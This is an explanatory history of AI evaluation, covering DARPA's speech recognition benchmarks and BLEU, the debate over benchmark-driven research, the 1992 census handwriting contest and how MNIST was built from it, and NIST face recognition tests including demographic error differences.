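$$\log P(O \mid W) + \lambda \log P(W) + \beta\,|W|$$

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound $O$. The second measures how likely people are to say those words. Lippmann notes that the best recognisers often estimated this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model learned its probabilities from text, by then more than 300 million words. The third term counts the words in the sequence. Raising $\beta$ makes the system insert more words and delete fewer.

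No theory of language gives the right values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, so a team tries different values on practice data and keeps those with the lowest word error rate. For this reason, DARPA divided its corpora into three parts, for training, tuning and the formal test. A group with a hand-written system could compute the same score, but someone then had to work out which rule had caused each error and rewrite it without breaking the others. Every extra hour of recordings improved a tuned system almost automatically, but mostly gave the group with hand-written rules more errors to examine.

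The amount of data grew accordingly, from about four hours of speech in Resource Management to up to 62 in the business-news collection and up to 240 in Switchboard. DARPA's teams needed a source for this data. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) explain that the Linguistic Data Consortium was set up in 1992 because researchers could not get hold of shareable data.

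DARPA's tests favoured statistical methods, but by 1992 researchers who used these methods were helping to design the tests. Janet Baker, who had worked on statistical speech recognition since the 1970s, led the design of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, and the twelve-member coordinating committee included people from IBM and AT&T. DARPA set up the newspaper task mainly because the researchers' models needed more data than the flight queries could supply. When the committee tried to settle on a standard test in 1992, some members wanted no limit on training data, while others wanted everyone to train on the same set so that a better score would mean a better method. They couldn't agree and recommended several alternatives.

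### Messages and translations

DARPA applied the same approach to written language. In the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987, programs read naval messages or news stories and filled in a form recording who did what to whom, and where. The score combined precision (the share of a program's answers that were right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it found). If there were 100 right answers to find and a program filled in 80 blanks, 60 of them correctly, it had a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Even with shared data and automatic marking, programs built on hand-written patterns stayed competitive with statistical ones well into the 1990s, probably because a few hundred marked-up stories were enough for people to write rules from but too few for statistical programs to learn from.

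Translation is harder to mark, because a sentence has many good translations. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* gives 2001 as the first year of its machine translation tests, and the following year IBM researchers published a score called BLEU that made automatic marking practical. It compares a translation with one or more human versions, called references:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

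Here $p_1$ is the share of the translation's words that also occur in a reference, $p_2$ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. $B$ lowers the score of translations that are too short. Suppose one human translator writes "the minister left the city on Friday" and a second writes "the minister departed from the city on Friday".

| Machine translation | BLEU, first reference only | BLEU, both references |
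|---|---|---|
| the minister left the city on Sunday | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| on Friday the minister departed from the city | 0 | 0.77 |

The first translation gets the day wrong and the second is correct, but with one reference the correct one scores zero because none of its three-word sequences match. A second reference helps a lot, which is why Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, give BLEU as an example of a score that allows for several right answers. Even then, the translation with the wrong day scores higher. In practice, testers pool the counts over many sentences, which removes the zeros, but BLEU still gives higher scores to familiar phrasing.

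BLEU gave higher scores to systems that reproduced the phrases human translators use, and a program trained on human translations learns those phrases directly. A program built from a dictionary and grammar rules might choose equally good words and get no credit for them. But BLEU can't have started the statistical approach, since IBM researchers had published statistical translation methods more than ten years earlier.

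### Koch and Peterson's thesis

Koch and Peterson think Wayne's reform had consequences far beyond speech research. They distinguish two ways scientists judge work. In "organic" evaluation, researchers review and cite one another's papers over years and weigh many qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity, efficiency and how well a theory explains things. In "formal" evaluation, someone in charge picks one quality and measures it. They say most sciences reserve formal evaluation for applied work, while AI adopted it for nearly everything.

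Koch and Peterson argue that until the 1980s, AI researchers had large grants with few conditions and no means of settling their disagreements. In their account, DARPA then chose the problems itself and made predictive accuracy the measure of success, which let in statistical methods that theorists had looked down on. Researchers gave up some freedom and got real progress in return. Large datasets and fast chips arrived around 2012, and deep learning, which gained most from them, crowded out its rivals. Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture, after the farming of a single crop, but they also say AI's most dramatic progress came largely because its researchers let outsiders set the agenda.

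They support this with 45 interviews and a count of papers. The interviewees include officials at DARPA and NIST who introduced the tests, and John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's winning system and remembers linguists calling hidden Markov models "dumb engineering". These people are well placed to describe what happened in 1987, but they ran or won the tests and were speaking more than thirty years later, so they could be expected to remember the tests as important.

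Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches, and estimated how quickly papers on each were appearing. The rate for deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013. The rates for the other four stayed level, so their share of the rapidly growing field shrank.

The count supports the last step of the argument much better than the first. It starts six years after the first DARPA test, so it can't show researchers moving from rules to statistics. None of the 14 conferences specialises in speech, the field DARPA reformed first. A sudden change in 2013 is also hard to attribute to something an agency did in 1987, especially since Koch and Peterson themselves describe the two decades in between as unusually varied. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each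 popular for a time, and all competed on benchmarks.

Koch and Peterson answer that other habits kept accuracy from dominating evaluation during those decades. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as test results. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone later replaced most of these plots. On this view, DARPA's reform contributed to the monoculture, which came only after the other habits had disappeared.

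A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, revises the mechanism. It describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks rewarded the accuracy at which large neural networks excelled, and the networks became harder to judge except by benchmark because nobody could see how they worked. This account is more convincing because it explains why the change came so fast. It also gives DARPA a smaller role, because if benchmarking came to dominate AI through deep learning, much of that dominance dates from a quarter of a century after Wayne's first test.

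### Other explanations

The thesis is that the tests brought statistics into language research and prepared the way for deep learning. There is better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

Hidden Markov models predate the tests and were already used in James Baker's Dragon. Frederick Jelinek managed IBM's speech recognition group from 1972, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, and by 1985 he had published a description of a dictation system that used trigram models. IBM developed the main parts of the winning method outside any government contest, so the tests could at most have spread it.

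The tests probably did spread hidden Markov models. The word-by-word score, the large training sets and the lack of a limit on computing all favoured the method. Carnegie Mellon lost in 1987 with hand-written rules but soon had one of the best hidden Markov systems, Sphinx. One would expect such a switch if the tests had changed minds, but it might have happened anyway, because Baker had built Dragon, an earlier hidden Markov system, at the same university. The practice of testing spread further than the method, and DARPA funded only some of the work that adopted testing. Church and Hestness recall that few language papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, and that almost all did ten years later.

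Church and Hestness also give reasons unrelated to DARPA for the revival of data-driven methods in the 1990s. They associate it with the IBM speech group and AT&T Bell Labs, and suggest, half seriously, that the field swings between theory and data about every twenty years because each generation rebels against its teachers. Computers were also getting faster and digital text more plentiful. Makhoul himself thinks linguists had dismissed hidden Markov models largely because earlier computers were too slow, and digital data too scarce, to train them. On that evidence, the statistical approach would have won eventually even without DARPA. But DARPA collected the data, paid for the work during a bad decade for AI funding and staged a comparison that the losing side accepted, which may well have saved several years.

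The link to deep learning is much weaker. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals', had almost the same design as one Yann LeCun built in 1989. But it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, which faster graphics chips and ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled pictures made possible. Researchers had ranked systems by accuracy throughout those 23 years, and for much of that time neural networks were out of favour. Since the scoring rule hadn't changed, the new hardware and data are more likely to have caused deep learning's rise.

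ImageNet was also an academic project, run by neither DARPA nor NIST. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls it inseparable from the deep learning revolution. Its organisers inherited a way of working that DARPA had made respectable, though they could also have learned it from information retrieval researchers, who had used shared test collections since the 1960s. Afterwards the money came mostly from companies. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least 20 billion, and they quote Ken Church as saying, "NIST no longer matters." A related study by Koch and his co-authors, which they discussed with AIhub, found that about 12 institutions had created the datasets behind at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

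By 2026 the benchmarks that get the most attention may not serve the purpose Wayne intended. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that they now serve companies' market positioning more than scientific measurement. If so, benchmarks are bringing back the glamour Pierce criticized, which they were meant to keep out.

### Machines and human listeners

Pierce would have wanted to know how well the systems worked outside the test. In a DARPA-funded study, Lippmann, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, collected experiments that tested people and machines on the same or similar recordings.

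| Speech | Machine word error rate | Human word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Naval queries, with a list of permitted word pairs | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Naval queries, any word order allowed | 17% | 2% (on nonsense sentences) |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences with loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Business news, headset microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
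| Switchboard telephone calls | 43% | 4% |

Some of the human figures are unreliable and the machine figures are too favorable, but the gaps between them are so large that these faults hardly matter. The 0.1% human error rate comes from one listener who missed three words out of 2,561, and the business-news figures are majority votes of three people, which removes slips of attention. For the machine figures, Lippmann took the best system for each task. No single system could have matched all those results, because each had been tuned to its own corpus and did worse on the others.

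On the naval queries, the machine's errors rose almost fivefold without the list of permitted word pairs. People could recognize the words in sentences like "the cuff golf told the hold dive" with very little help from grammar. Much of the fall in error rates had come from information about what a speaker was likely to say, as it had for Harpy, and the machines still recognized speech sounds poorly.

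DARPA took several years to start testing robustness. In March 1987 the speakers wore noise-cancelling headsets, nobody else was allowed to talk in the room, and the staff could ask for a sentence again if someone coughed. Pallett balanced the speakers by region, but all of those whose education he recorded had a university degree. The *Wall Street Journal* collection then added a second recording of each sentence, made through one of many different microphones. In 1994 the programme tested speech with car noise in a "spoke", a side test next to the main "hub", and in 1995 it used four microphones in a hub test. A NIST chart reproduced in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* shows separate results for noisy speech and varied microphones.

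In response to these tests, IBM's researchers developed a method that adjusted the recogniser using a few seconds of noise. Lippmann credits it with the 12.8% error rate in the table, where systems without such a method had error rates above 40%. But the organisers had supplied samples of the noise beforehand and kept it steady, so this was a mild form of distribution shift. Real noise is rarely so predictable. In a separate study of spoken digits, noise as loud as the voice raised the recognisers' error rates from about 2% to nearly 100%, or to 40% with the best adaptation, while people's error rates stayed below 1%.

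Lippmann also warned that many of the best recognisers could turn ordinary background sounds into well-formed sentences. An official is said to have shown the same weakness twenty years earlier, in the 1970s, by barking at a chess program.

Engineers' rule of thumb was that a system did two to four times worse in the field than in an evaluation. Church and Hestness call the difference Godfrey's Gap, after Jack Godfrey, who led the collection of Switchboard and noticed how far results on standard tests exceeded results on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Funders tried to close the gap with tests on surprise languages and on very small amounts of data. On Switchboard, the human advantage eventually disappeared, and companies reported error rates within the range at which human transcribers disagree with one another. Church and Hestness still doubted that the machines were as good as people,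 because the machines made mistakes no person would make. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021), Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google likewise found that systems with impressive benchmark results performed poorly when put to a different use.

The relevant harm in these tasks was that a machine, or a person relying on it, might act on words nobody had said. Word error rate gave no extra weight to dangerous mistakes, and the 1987 procedures gave no credit for declining to answer, since a sentence the system rejected still counted in the total. Pallett asked each team to document its grammar and system design, and DARPA made competitors share their methods, so other researchers could learn how a system had been built. But no scoring rule rewarded a team for being able to explain why its system had recognized one word and not another. Church and Hestness,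 who are glad the tests happened, complain that publication now depends on little besides numbers, and that researchers have come to treat it as an advantage of machine learning that nobody needs to discuss how it works.

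## The 1992 census handwriting contest and the MNIST dataset

For almost three decades, staff at the US Census Bureau heard claims that machines would soon read handwriting, and most proved premature. In the late 1980s the bureau asked NIST to help check such claims, and after the 1990 census the two agencies held a contest, the First Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference. The contest did not establish which method was best, but researchers kept using its images long after they had forgotten its rankings, because Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges rearranged them into MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that became a standard benchmark for machine learning.

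### The task and the rules

To read a census form, a computer has to find each answer, cut the handwriting into separate characters, recognise the characters and use context to correct mistakes. The contest covered only recognition. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) explains that the field had long treated this step as the best sign of progress. The organisers also wanted to test a newer view, that recognition was no longer the step that limited accuracy.

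Twenty-nine organisations from North America and Europe joined, although NIST offered no prize, contract or grant. Each received a disc with more than 300,000 labelled characters for training, and later a second disc with about 85,000 unlabelled ones, nearly 59,000 of them digits. They had two weeks to send back their answers. Three dropped out, and the other 26 returned results for more than 45 systems.

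The teams ran the test unsupervised on their own premises. NIST's staff recognised that a team might be tempted to have a person correct some answers to impress a sponsor or customer. Teams could also train on their own collections of handwriting instead of NIST's. NIST and the bureau told potential buyers not to rely on the scores and to test any system on their own data.

### Did one family of methods win?

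Most of the programs worked in two stages. The first turned the image into a list of features, such as strokes, holes or the output of a filter, and the second used these to choose a character. A nearest-neighbour program makes this choice by looking up the stored examples most like the new one, whereas a neural network computes its answer. These six entries give an idea of the range:

| Entry | Features | Classifier | Digit error | Capitals | Lower case |
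|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR Systems | Hand-coded filters | Neural network | 1.56% | 5.7% | 13.7% |
| AT&T, first entry | Grey levels of the image | Nearest neighbour | 3.16% | 6.6% | 13.8% |
| AEG | Statistical summary of the image | Polynomial fitted to data | 3.43% | 3.7% | 12.7% |
| AT&T, second entry | Learned by the network | Neural network | 3.67% | 5.6% | 14.1% |
| University of Bologna | Rules | Nearest neighbour | 4.35% | 6.2% | 15.5% |
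| NIST, second entry | Wave-shaped filters | Neural network | 9.19% | 23.1% | 31.2% |

About half the systems got fewer than 5% of the digits wrong, and the worst got 20.7% wrong. A person who classified the first 10,000 test digits, at about two a second, got 1.57% wrong. OCR Systems, a Pennsylvania company, matched this human reader on digits, and its error rate was less than half that of its nearest rival.

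OCR Systems' program used a neural network, but its lead is weak evidence for neural networks in general. The next four entries were two nearest-neighbour programs from Elsag Bailey, another from AT&T, and AEG's polynomial. AEG also had the lowest error rates on both kinds of letters. Neural networks did well or badly depending on who had built them. OCR Systems had also trained its program on a very large private collection whose size it kept secret, so nobody could tell how much of its lead came from the method. But private data was not enough by itself, since Recognition Equipment Inc. and Symbus also trained on their own collections and had error rates of 4.0% and 4.7%.

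Hand-written rules did not lose here, as they had in the speech tests, partly because NIST used the word "rule" differently. It called a stage rule-based if a programmer had fixed the procedure in advance, even if that procedure was a statistical formula. Teams tried every combination of learned and rule-based stages, and each produced at least one accurate system. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that "good people can make almost anything work".

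In *Effectiveness of Feature and Classifier Algorithms in Character Recognition Systems* (1992), Charles Wilson, who led the NIST group, looked more closely at 11 of the systems. Neural and part-neural systems had digit error rates between 3.67% and 4.84%, except for NIST's own at about 5%, and the others had rates between 4.35% and 5.07%. Because the ranges overlapped and each figure was uncertain by about 0.3 points, he found no clear superiority for neural networks. His sample left out the six most accurate entries. A neural network had the best score among those six, but competing methods had several of the next best.

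Wilson also found that very different programs tended to give the same answers. Most teams had reported error rates below 0.5% on their training digits, far lower than on the test. He thought the training data might be limiting all the methods in the same way.

A result like this gave researchers little reason to switch methods, so the ranking probably had little influence on them. AT&T's neural network was also older than the contest, since LeCun and his colleagues had published a similar design by 1990. NIST only asked teams to report their computing time, whereas ARPA's speech contest of the 1970s had limited it. A limit would have put AT&T's nearest-neighbour program at a serious disadvantage, because the program read 0.3 digits a second and would have taken more than two days to finish the digit test. The company's neural network could finish in a little over three hours.

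### Declining to answer

A census office doesn't need a program that can read everything. A clerk can type in the doubtful digits, provided the program can pick them out. NIST therefore asked the teams to submit a confidence level for each answer or, failing that, a list of the answers their program would reject. The rejection rate $r$ is the share of characters that a program declines to read, and the error rate $e(r)$ is the share of wrong answers among those it accepts. Out of $N$ characters, the number of errors that it catches by rejecting them is

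$$N\,\big[\,e(0) - (1-r)\,e(r)\,\big]$$

If each program read 1,000 digits and rejected its 100 least confident answers, AT&T's nearest-neighbour program would go from about 32 errors to about 6, an error rate of 0.69% on the remaining 900 digits. Roughly 25 of its 100 rejected answers would therefore be wrong. OCR Systems' program would go from about 16 errors to 13 or 14. Its rejections would remove about two errors, hardly more than rejecting digits at random.

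| Digit error rate when the program rejects | Nothing | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR Systems | 1.56% | 1.50% | 1.66% | 2.62% |
| AT&T, nearest neighbour | 3.16% | 0.69% | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| AEG | 3.43% | 0.67% | 0.29% | 0.32% |
| AT&T, neural network | 3.67% | 0.76% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

When the programs could reject a tenth of the digits, the winner had the highest error rate of the four. Its confidence levels were misleading, because the half of the digits it was most confident about contained most of its errors. With a tenth of the digits rejected, AT&T's program left about nine fewer errors per 1,000 digits than OCR Systems' program did with no rejection, but a clerk would have to type the 100 rejected digits. For a census office, this is worthwhile if an unnoticed error costs more than about 11 times as much as typing a digit, assuming the clerk makes no mistakes.

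The relevant harm was a wrong figure entering official records unnoticed. The rejection curves measured how well a program could avoid this, so they were the closest thing to a safety score in the contest. The 1987 speech tests had given no credit for declining to answer. But Wilkinson and colleagues treated the error rates with no rejection as the definitive scores, so a team that wanted to rank high still had little reason to improve its confidence levels. Some participants objected to ranking systems by one number, and one proposed a score based on the whole curve. Another wanted NIST to test whether programs would reject marks that were not characters.

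### Census workers and schoolchildren

Most participants noticed that the test characters looked different from the training characters and seemed harder to read. There was a clear distribution shift, because census field workers had written the training set and 500 high school students had written the test set, on forms they filled in during maths and science classes.

At a participant's suggestion, Patrick Grother of NIST measured the effect by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training a program on one part of the data and testing it on another. He took 500 writers from each group and divided them into ten sets of 50. For tests within a group, he trained a program on nine sets and tested it on the tenth, so it never met the same person's handwriting twice. For tests between groups, he trained it on 450 writers from one group and tested it on the other. The program, a relative of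 nearest neighbour, had these error rates on digits:

| Trained on | Tested on census workers | Tested on students |
|---|---|---|
| 450 census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| 450 students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

A program trained on census workers' digits misread 1.7% of other census workers' digits and 6.8% of students' digits. About two of the five percentage points between those rates arose because the students' digits were harder to read, since even a program trained on students' digits misread 3.8% of them. The other three came from training on the wrong group. The program trained on students' digits did about equally well on both groups, so the students' digits were also more varied. With letters, neither group's writing was clearly harder to read, but programs again did better on the group they had been trained on.

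Two companies showed that different training data could reduce the errors. Kodak added 2,310 European-style sevens, which have a bar through the stem, to about 180,000 training digits and changed nothing else. Its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%, or nearly 400 fewer mistakes over the whole test. After the conference, AEG ran its digit program again, this time trained on its own collection, and its error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.9%.

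Kodak learned from its first run that it needed crossed sevens, so its second score is not a clean held-out result. Elsag Bailey knew that such adjustments could help but said it had changed nothing after receiving the test disc.

Wilkinson and colleagues suspected two causes for the difference between the groups. The first was motivation. NIST had obtained forms from only 2,100 of 3,400 field workers, presumably the more conscientious ones, whereas the students had no choice. NIST thought the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the public filling in a census form. If so, the harder test was also more realistic.

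The second suspected cause was the software that cut the forms into separate characters. NIST had used an older version for the census workers' forms, and it often failed when characters touched or overlapped. From 500 forms, which should have held 65,000 digits, the older version extracted 53,449, while the newer version extracted 58,646 from the students' forms. If the lost digits were the hardest to read, the older software had made the training set artificially easy.

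Grother could not separate the two causes without running the new software on the old forms. He thought the different pattern for letters weakened the case that the writers were the cause. However, the software is unlikely to explain why crossed sevens were far more common among the students, so the groups probably wrote somewhat differently.

### How the two groups became MNIST

Burges, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had served on the committee that organised the contest. He and another member, Thomas Vogl, compiled the participants' suggestions for the next one. One suggestion was for NIST to divide the students' characters into training and test sets. Another was to run two tests, one with matching training and test data and one with mismatched data, because both situations occur in practice.

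MNIST provided the matching test. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, say that one aim of LeCun, Cortes and Burges was to have training and test sets with similar distributions. They quote the original recipe, which Bottou and his colleagues published in 1994:

1. Put the digits of 250 students into the new training set and those of the other 250 into the new test set.
2. Fill each set up to 60,000 with digits by census workers, so that each group supplies about half.
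3. Shrink every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centre it in an image of 28 by 28.

No writer appears in both the training and test sets, so MNIST still tests whether a program can read the handwriting of people whose writing it was not trained on. But the writers in both sets come from the same two groups, so MNIST does not test whether a program can handle a new population, the difficulty that had troubled the teams in 1992. MNIST also left out the letters and the records of who had written each digit.

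The change made sense for comparing learning methods because everyone could train on the same digits with MNIST, whereas a team's score in 1992 had depended partly on whose handwriting it had. But a low error rate on MNIST was weak evidence of how well a program would read handwriting from other sources.

MNIST probably influenced research more than the contest's ranking did, since researchers whom NIST had never paid used it for more than twenty years. Its popularity fits Koch and Peterson's thesis that benchmark accuracy displaced other ways of judging AI research. It fits less well with the idea that government sponsors steered research, because the government's test contained a distribution shift that researchers removed.

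NIST may not have planned the shift, however. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) describes the students as a deliberately challenging new population, but according to the 1992 report, participants pointed out the difference and NIST then tried to explain it.

### The lost test digits

MNIST's makers released only 10,000 of their 60,000 test digits, and the other 50,000 disappeared. By 2019 hundreds of papers had reported results on the public 10,000, and many researchers worried that programs had gradually adapted to those images.

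Yadav and Bottou recovered the missing digits by working out how the original software had processed NIST's images. They wrote their own version, then repeatedly compared its output with the known MNIST training digits pixel by pixel and corrected the differences. They then trained LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, which misclassified 0.82% of the public test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. Some of the gap may be chance, because the margins of error (0.2 and 0.1 points) overlap slightly.

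Scores on the public digits had therefore become slightly too high, but they still ranked programs fairly well. Recht and his colleagues had found the same for two image benchmarks, though they could not be sure that their new images were as easy as the old ones. Yadav and Bottou controlled for difficulty better, because the public and lost digits came from the same original test set.

They attribute the stable rankings to the fact that everyone used the same digits. Suppose program A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and program B gets 170 wrong. Taken separately, each error rate is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so the two can't be told apart. But most of the errors may be on digits that defeat both programs. If $n_A$ digits defeat only A and $n_B$ defeat only B, then A is worse, with 95% confidence, when

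$$n_A - n_B \;\geq\; 1.7\,\sqrt{n_A + n_B}$$

With $n_A = 40$ and $n_B = 10$, the left side is 30 and the right side is about 12, so B is clearly better. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this conclusion would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same test set.

A quarter-century of reusing MNIST's public test digits seems to have done modest damage compared with the 1992 shift from census workers' handwriting to students'. LeNet-5's error rate was about a third higher on the lost digits than on the public ones. Grother's program made nearly four-fifths more errors on students' digits when it had trained on census workers' digits instead of other students'. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different programs, but it suggests that MNIST's makers had removed the larger problem from the test.

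### From digits to ZIP codes

Programs have since reached 99.87% accuracy on the public MNIST digits, or 13 errors in 10,000. The 1992 participants already wanted to move beyond single characters. Given a choice for the next contest, they overwhelmingly preferred answers about occupation and industry from real census forms over random strings of letters.

Wagstaff used the recovered records of who wrote each digit to build a more realistic test, in which one person writes all five digits of an American ZIP code. The best network she tried got 0.83% of single digits wrong but 2.99% of ZIP codes. About half of the ZIP code errors produced a code that doesn't exist, which a sorting machine could detect. The rest produced a valid code for another place, so a letter could be sent there without the error being detected.

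The error rate also depended on the address, because some digits are harder to read than others and ZIP codes are assigned by region. The same network made no errors on codes from one part of Vermont but misread 8% of those from part of Los Angeles. An older type of program was worse on average, but its error rate in the area around Wyoming was five percentage points lower than the network's.

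## NIST face recognition tests

Face recognition software compares photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. In the early 1990s, researchers often reported that their programs recognised more than 95% of faces, but they usually tested them on their own photographs of fewer than 50 people. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the Defense Department's counterdrug office tried to make such results comparable. Between 1993 and 1998 it spent more than $6.5 million on FERET, a programme of research contracts, shared photographs and tests. NIST has run its own face recognition tests since 1999, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025).

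### From FERET to a permanent test

The counterdrug office chose five teams from 24 proposals, partly because their approaches differed. A group at George Mason University, working independently of the developers, photographed 1,199 people and photographed some of them again more than two years later.

The first FERET test, in August 1994, used a database of 316 people. It also measured how well programs rejected people who were not in the database and recognised people whose heads were turned. In September 1996 each program compared 3,323 images with 3,816 others, and the organisers reported separate scores for pairs taken on the same day, in different light, on different days and more than a year apart. FERET therefore measured some kinds of robustness from the start, whereas DARPA's speech tests did so only after several years.

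By 2018, companies had replaced the older face recognition methods with neural networks, so NIST's claim that FERET's algorithms formed the foundation of today's commercial systems was out of date. FERET's data and test procedures were used for longer. More than 100 outside groups received the development images, and a British government working group included the evaluation method in its guidance.

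NIST called its own series the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Since 2017, developers of one-to-one software have been able to submit a new version every four months instead of waiting for the next contest. NIST later renamed the series the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and moved related tasks, such as estimating age, into a separate programme.

### Two tasks and two kinds of error

In one-to-one matching, the software checks a claimed identity, for example by comparing a traveller's face with a passport photograph. In one-to-many matching, it searches a whole database for a face. Either way, it converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and compares templates to get a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software declares a match if the score reaches it.

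A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to link two pictures of one person. Suppose a tester compares 1,000 pairs of photographs that each show one person and 100,000 pairs that each show two people. The results of this invented test depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs matched | False match rate |
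|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 30 | 3% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 70 | 80 | 8% | 1 | 0.001% |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. At a locked door, a second attempt usually fixes a false non-match, but a false match lets in an impostor.

False matches matter more in a search, because the software has to reject everyone in the database. If it compares a stranger separately with $N$ people, and each comparison has false match rate $m$, the chance of at least one false match is

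$$1-(1-m)^N \approx Nm$$

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, gives the example of an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A rate that looks tiny for one comparison can be serious in a search. A woman who isn't in the database has about an 18% chance of matching someone who is, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

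### Testing sealed software

Developers send NIST compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code, so companies can take part without giving away trade secrets. NIST tests the software on its own computers, using government photographs that developers never see, and publishes the results under each developer's name. This prevents the cheating that NIST worried about in its 1992 handwriting contest, where teams ran the test on their own premises.

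The design allows a fair comparison of finished programs but reveals little about why one is better. A company might have a better network, more training photographs or cleaner labels, and the ranking doesn't show which. NIST does measure speed and template size. In 2018 the leading programs' templates ranged from 256 to more than 4,000 bytes. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) interprets this range as a sign that developers were still using diverse approaches. Developers get no credit for making a sealed program interpretable, since nobody outside the company can inspect it.

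Participation is free, and IARPA paid cash prizes in a 2017 contest run with NIST. But the ranking covers only those who enter. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) describes NIST's data as the best available, but points out that some vendors don't submit their software and that NIST doesn't test cloud services. It adds that the figures have not been peer reviewed, so people accept them because of NIST's reputation.

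### Did the tests bring in neural networks?

In 2018 NIST repeated its October 2013 test exactly, searching for police mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people. The best programs had improved enormously:

| What counts as a miss | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right person is not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| The right person is not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
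| The right person scores below a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

The much-quoted 20-fold improvement applies when a person reviews the candidates. The improvement was about sixfold when the software worked without human review and was limited to false alarms in one of every 1,000 searches for people not in the database. On a harder database of 12 million people, the best program missed 10.7% of matches under the same limit.

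Grother and his colleagues attribute the gains to convolutional neural networks, which learn to detect visual patterns and combine them into larger ones. The programs were sealed, so this explanation must rest partly on information from outside the test. But it is very plausible, because researchers had published many such networks by then, and the new programs did well in conditions those networks were known to handle, such as poor lighting and turned heads.

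The tests seem to have recorded the change in methods more than they caused it. Between NIST's 2010 and 2013 tests, the leading company, NEC, cut its misses by only about 30%, and its rivals cut theirs by about 10%. A year after the 2018 report, the same team credited the gains to well-funded research in industry and universities, free software, labelled photographs from the web and faster graphics chips. Most university groups working on face recognition never entered NIST's tests and competed instead on academic benchmarks such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* likewise describes academic benchmarks as crucial for driving research and NIST's tests as an indicator of how good deployed systems are.

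The tests may still have sped up adoption among companies. Developers received technical feedback after the first round in February 2018, and by June some had cut their misses by up to a factor of five. By then at least 28 developers had beaten the best program from 2013. Companies had a strong reason to switch if their customers could see them falling behind, though they would probably have had to switch eventually even without the tests.

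NIST measured the new programs' limits separately. When 18 years had passed between photographs, Microsoft's program failed to rank the right person first in 1.6% of searches, and one competitor's failed in 15.4%. None of the five programs that NIST tested on twins could tell identical twins apart.

### The 2019 demographic study

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how error rates vary with race, sex and age. The team ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were American mugshots and photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had labels for race. For the other images, the team used country of birth as a stand-in, choosing 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

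False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The main patterns in one-to-one matching were as follows:

| | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Region of birth | Highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia; lowest for Eastern Europeans | In border photographs, higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
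| Race, in US mugshots | Highest for American Indians; also raised for African Americans and Asians | Higher for Asians and American Indians; lowest for black people |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |
| Age | Highest for the oldest adults and youngest children | Often higher for younger people, with many exceptions |

Several algorithms from China, however, had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This suggests that training data matters, but the study did not test causes. In one-to-many searches of mugshots, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women, but some programs from Idemia, a French company, and several other developers had no detectable differences in false positives. One of these programs, from NEC, was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

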